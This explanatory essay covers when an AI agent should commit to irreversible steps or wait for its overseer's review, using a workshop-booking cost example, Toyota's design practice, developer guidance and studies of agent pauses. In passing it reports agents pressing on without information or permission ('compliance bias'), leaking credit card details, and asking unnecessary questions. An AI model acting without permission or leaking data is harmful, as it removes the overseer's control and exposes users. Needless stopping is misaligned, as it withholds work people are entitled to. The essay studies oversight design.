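If the agent could take a step now or after the director's next review, it should commit now if

cost of waiting for the review > chance of a correction by then × reversal cost.

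This is the threshold for committing or waiting when the new information comes from the overseer. Corrections that would come after the review don't count, because waiting for the review wouldn't avoid them.

Suppose the agent has chosen Lisbon, the director will next review its work in ten days, and there is a 10 per cent chance that she will then move the workshop to Vienna. The reversal costs below are for a move after step 30. The losses from waiting are invented, and represent rising fares, halls that fill up and speakers who accept other invitations.

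| Step | Loss from waiting ten days | Chance of correction × reversal cost | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invite the speakers | €80 | 10% × €12 = €1.20 | Commit |
| Reserve hotel rooms | €20 | 10% × €4 = €0.40 | Commit |
| Pay the deposit | €40 | 10% × €3,006 = €301 | Wait |
| Buy six tickets | €120 | 10% × €2,124 = €212 | Wait |
| Announce the workshop | €40 | 10% × €1,502 = €150 | Wait |

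The €12 for the speakers doesn't include any annoyance if the city changes. The agent should still invite them unless a change would do more than €800 of harm.

The better choice can change quickly. If another customer is about to book the hall and finding a similar one would cost €800, waiting becomes worse than taking the €301 risk of paying now.

The agent can also ask the director about the deposit, tickets and announcement together. The message might take €15 worth of the director's time and delay all three for a day, which loses another €20. Asking therefore costs €35, compared with €200 for waiting ten days and an expected €663 for going ahead. Asking about the hotel rooms wouldn't be worthwhile, because reserving them risks only 40 cents.

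### Four schedules

The agent would need several estimates to apply this rule to every step, so a developer may prefer to give it a simpler schedule.

The simplest approach is to fix everything at the start. The agent shows the director its whole plan once, then makes every booking as soon as it can. This suits tasks where the request is complete and circumstances change little, like the questions that Otani and colleagues' agents answered by looking things up. It fails when the director finds out what she wants only by seeing part of the result. It takes very little of her time, but she has to spot every problem in the plan before any of the event has been arranged.

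An agent can instead defer each decision to the last responsible moment. Mary and Tom Poppendieck recommend this to programmers in *Lean Software Development* (2003), and define that moment as the point at which failing to decide would eliminate an important alternative. The agent has to recognise the moment before it passes, which is hard when a hall can get booked up without warning. Deferred decisions also tend to come due together, so the director may hear nothing for weeks and then get five urgent questions in two days.

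An agent that narrows by stages might settle the city, then the hall and speakers, then the programme, stopping for a review after each. The director knows when the agent will need her, and she can judge each stage by its actual results. But if she is slow to review a stage, all the work stops. And if the agent pays a deposit in the middle of a stage, the review comes too late to prevent it.

The agent can also commit freely to steps it can undo and wait before taking those it can't. Huang and colleagues suggest, for example, committing early on a familiar website, where an agent can undo a wrong click, but being cautious when automating a laboratory protocol. The director then gets only a few requests, all of them important. This schedule fails if the agent misjudges whether a step can be undone, or if hundreds of small changes add up to something that would take weeks to undo.

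### How often the overseer looks

The best schedule depends on when the director's reviews come. Suppose the agent can make the five bookings in the table at any time up to day 20. Each day of delay costs €20 for the deposit, tickets and announcement together, and €10 for the invitations and hotel rooms. As before, there is a 10 per cent chance that the director will move the workshop at her first review. An agent working in stages stops all work for two reviews, the first before it books anything. The table adds the cost of delay to the expected cost of reversal.

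| Schedule | Review every two days | Review every ten days | Review only after day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything at the start | €665 | €665 | €665 |
| Defer everything to day 20 | €600 | €600 | €1,265 |
| Work in two stages | €120 | €600 | €1,265 |
| Hold back only the deposit, tickets and announcement | €42 | €202 | €1,065 |

Frequent reviews let the agent work in stages or hold back a few steps without waiting long. If reviews happen every ten days, working in stages is no better than putting everything off. Holding back a few steps still works much better than the alternatives, because the agent can invite speakers and reserve rooms while it waits.

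If the director looks only at the end, fixing everything at the start becomes the best schedule instead of the worst. An agent that waits loses money, learns nothing, and then runs the same risk as if it had booked on the first day. It would do better to ask her one question before it starts. If she won't answer, it can pay a little more for bookings she can cancel.

Whether the agent should hold back also depends on how likely a correction is. With a review every ten days, holding back is better than booking everything at once if the chance of a move is above about 3 per cent, and that threshold drops to 0.6 per cent with a review every two days. Frequent reviews therefore make waiting worthwhile even when a correction is unlikely.

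The director's time also costs money. If each review costs €15, ten reviews in twenty days add €150 and two add €30, so holding back costs €192 in total with ten reviews and €232 with two. If each review costs €25, two reviews are cheaper, at €252 against €292.

The example favours holding back because the director can make only one correction and the agent knows exactly which bookings are hard to undo. If she might also object to the speakers or the programme, reviewing in stages would let her catch each problem before much work depended on it.

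### How Toyota narrows its designs

An agent can narrow its options by stages and still keep several open at each stage. *The Second Toyota Paradox* (1995), by Allen Ward, Jeffrey Liker and colleagues, describes how Toyota developed cars this way. Other carmakers typically picked one design early and revised it until the parts fitted together. A change to the body could then force the suspension engineers to redo their work, which could force another change to the body.

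In *Toyota's Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering* (1999), Sobek, Ward and Liker explain how Toyota's engineers carried several designs forward and eliminated them gradually. Each department works out the range of designs it could build, and together they look for designs that fall within everyone's range. They add detail as the set shrinks, and they check that a design is feasible before they commit to it. Once a department has told the others its range, it stays within that range, so the others can start work before it has made a final choice.

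Toyota considered more designs and made some decisions later than its competitors, yet it seemed to develop cars at least as quickly, probably because its engineers rarely had to undo a decision that other people's work depended on. But the evidence comes mainly from interviews and comparisons between companies. Toyota also had experienced engineers and close relationships with its suppliers, so we can't tell from these studies how much of its speed came from delaying decisions.

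The workshop agent could borrow the method by placing free holds on a hall in Lisbon and one in Vienna. It could tell the speakers that the workshop will be in one of those two cities on the agreed dates, and then keep that promise. The speakers could keep the dates free and prepare their talks, and the director could compare two real halls. The extra hold costs €2 to release. But if the second hall required a €3,000 deposit, keeping both would cost far more than the €665 expected loss it could prevent.

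### What developers ask of agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidance on when an agent should stop and check. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it partway, because a half-finished action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. This could happen if a workshop lost its organiser after step 30.

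Anthropic's constitution also acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. It asks Claude to look for ways around this, such as sending a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that people can easily see and reverse. But it asks for special caution about destructive actions, and says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. This is close to delaying only the actions that the agent can't undo.

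Claude Code's default settings follow a similar pattern, according to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025). The agent can read files in its working folder without asking, but needs approval before it changes code or systems. Users can give it standing permission for routine tasks and adjust its list of planned actions at any time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that notices on its own that a company is overspending on software subscriptions. The company would probably want a person to approve any cancellation.

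In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, the agent and the user agree on a scope of autonomy. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time, money and access it may use, and when it must pause. It always includes a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any helpers the agent brings in must keep to the same scope and obey orders to stop.

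In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to book everything for a business trip to London. The agent replies with its assumptions, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks whether to go ahead if it finds an itinerary that fits. One approval then covers the flights, hotel and transfers. This takes little of the user's attention, but the user approves before seeing any particular flight. A director who approved a city and a budget this way could still end up with a hall that gives no refunds.

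OpenAI therefore adds guidance for actions within the scope. The agent should prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and steps it can reverse itself over those that would need work from the user. When it plans an irreversible step, it should try to limit the damage from a failure or sudden stop, for example by making a backup, doing a dry run or writing down how to reverse the effects. Preferring steps the agent can reverse itself saves the user trouble, but might also favour bookings that only the agent can cancel. OpenAI partly addresses this by suggesting that the agent make its work easy for authorised people to monitor and interrupt.

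It is harder to find out where agents actually pause. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described how software controlled the agent's tools and 37 what records it kept, but only 6 clearly described where the checkpoints came and only 2 how to recover from a wrong action. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so typical ones may reveal less. But developers may have controls they don't publish.

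### How often people interrupt and agents ask

People seem to change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. In Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy, users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user.

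Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. A new user who rejects a bad action at the approval stage doesn't need to interrupt it later. Experienced users may also give Claude longer or harder jobs, where more can go wrong per turn.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude stopped work, its most common reasons were:

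| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect test results or diagnostic information | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

More than a third of the stops therefore let the user choose while the choice was still open. But Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. Claude also did the classifying, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

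An overseer can do less when an agent needs less help. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These were mostly software projects with expert users, so the director of a workshop might not be able to reduce oversight as safely.

### Training an agent when to ask

Developers can't rely on ordinary training to teach an agent when to commit. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that tests and training both reward agents for carrying on when they lack information or permission, which they call compliance bias. An agent that guesses a missing detail correctly usually gets full marks, while one that stops to ask may run out of steps and get none. They cite Kapoor and colleagues, who found that some graders give zero to an agent that declines to act and also to one that leaks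 a user's credit card details.

Their remedy is to have software check three conditions before each action:

- If a required detail is missing, the agent asks for that detail.
- If the agent can't confirm the current state, it makes one limited check and then either continues or hands over to a person.
- If the action would make a binding commitment that nobody has clearly approved, the agent explains the consequences and asks for approval.

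The software blocks only the next action, so the task can continue once the agent has what it needs. In a preliminary test, it stopped 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions and let the agent carry out 75 to 92 per cent of authorised ones. For the workshop agent, the third condition would block the deposit even if the agent was confident that the director wanted Lisbon.

Training can also reward good questions. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on how well a whole simulated conversation turned out instead of on how good the next reply looked. A question that delays the answer can earn a reward if it leads to a better result. In a study with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6 per cent and the time people spent fell by 10.4 per cent. The tasks involved working on text with a chatbot, where a wrong guess only wastes some time, so the model had no reason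 to learn special caution about payments.

Agents can learn when to plan in a similar way. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), Paglieri and colleagues studied agents in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. Agents that planned before every action did worse than those that planned less often, but never planning also limited them. The researchers first trained a model on examples with plans at varying intervals, then let it learn by trial and error when a new plan was worthwhile. The trained agents reached harder goals, and did better still when they followed plans written by people.

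Leaving the timing to an untrained model is riskier. Huang and colleagues tested a version of their hybrid agent in which the model decided when to rely on guesses. When Gemini wrote formal descriptions of the environment, this version had more failed attempts than either the fully cautious or the fully aggressive design.

### Whether constant checks breed careless approval

Every schedule that relies on the overseer assumes that she reads what she approves. The usual objection is that someone who gets too many requests will approve them all without reading them. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent, and OpenAI gives the same reason for not asking for approval of trivial actions.

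Some evidence supports this worry. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that people approve 93 per cent of an agent's permission requests. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 requests would do damage. A careful user might reject those 20 and 50 others, while a careless user might approve all 20 and reject 70 harmless ones. Both would approve 93 per cent of the requests. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many of the damaging requests people approve.

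The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests at least some people keep paying attention after they stop approving each step. Research on other kinds of automation also gives reasons not to remove people entirely. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people who are left out of a process lose the skill and attention they need when it fails. They also cite a 2025 study by Natali and colleagues, in which pausing when there was real uncertainty matched people's intentions better than full automation or full manual control.

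When and how often an agent checks in therefore matter more than whether it does. Suppose the workshop agent asks the director about only the deposit, the tickets and the announcement, and she catches a wrong city nine times out of ten. The expected loss falls from €665 to about €68. If it asks about all forty steps and she gets so tired of the requests that she catches the mistake only half the time, the expected loss is about €332. The extra 37 requests would have to prevent other losses to make up the difference.

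Another way to reduce requests is to let software approve routine actions. The programmer Simon Willison considers Claude Code's automatic approval mode better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11 per cent of cases. For the workshop, the director could let software approve the hotel rooms and requests for quotes, and decide on the €3,000 deposit herself. The request should include the refund terms and reach her before the agent pays, while the other hall is still on hold, so that she has a real choice.
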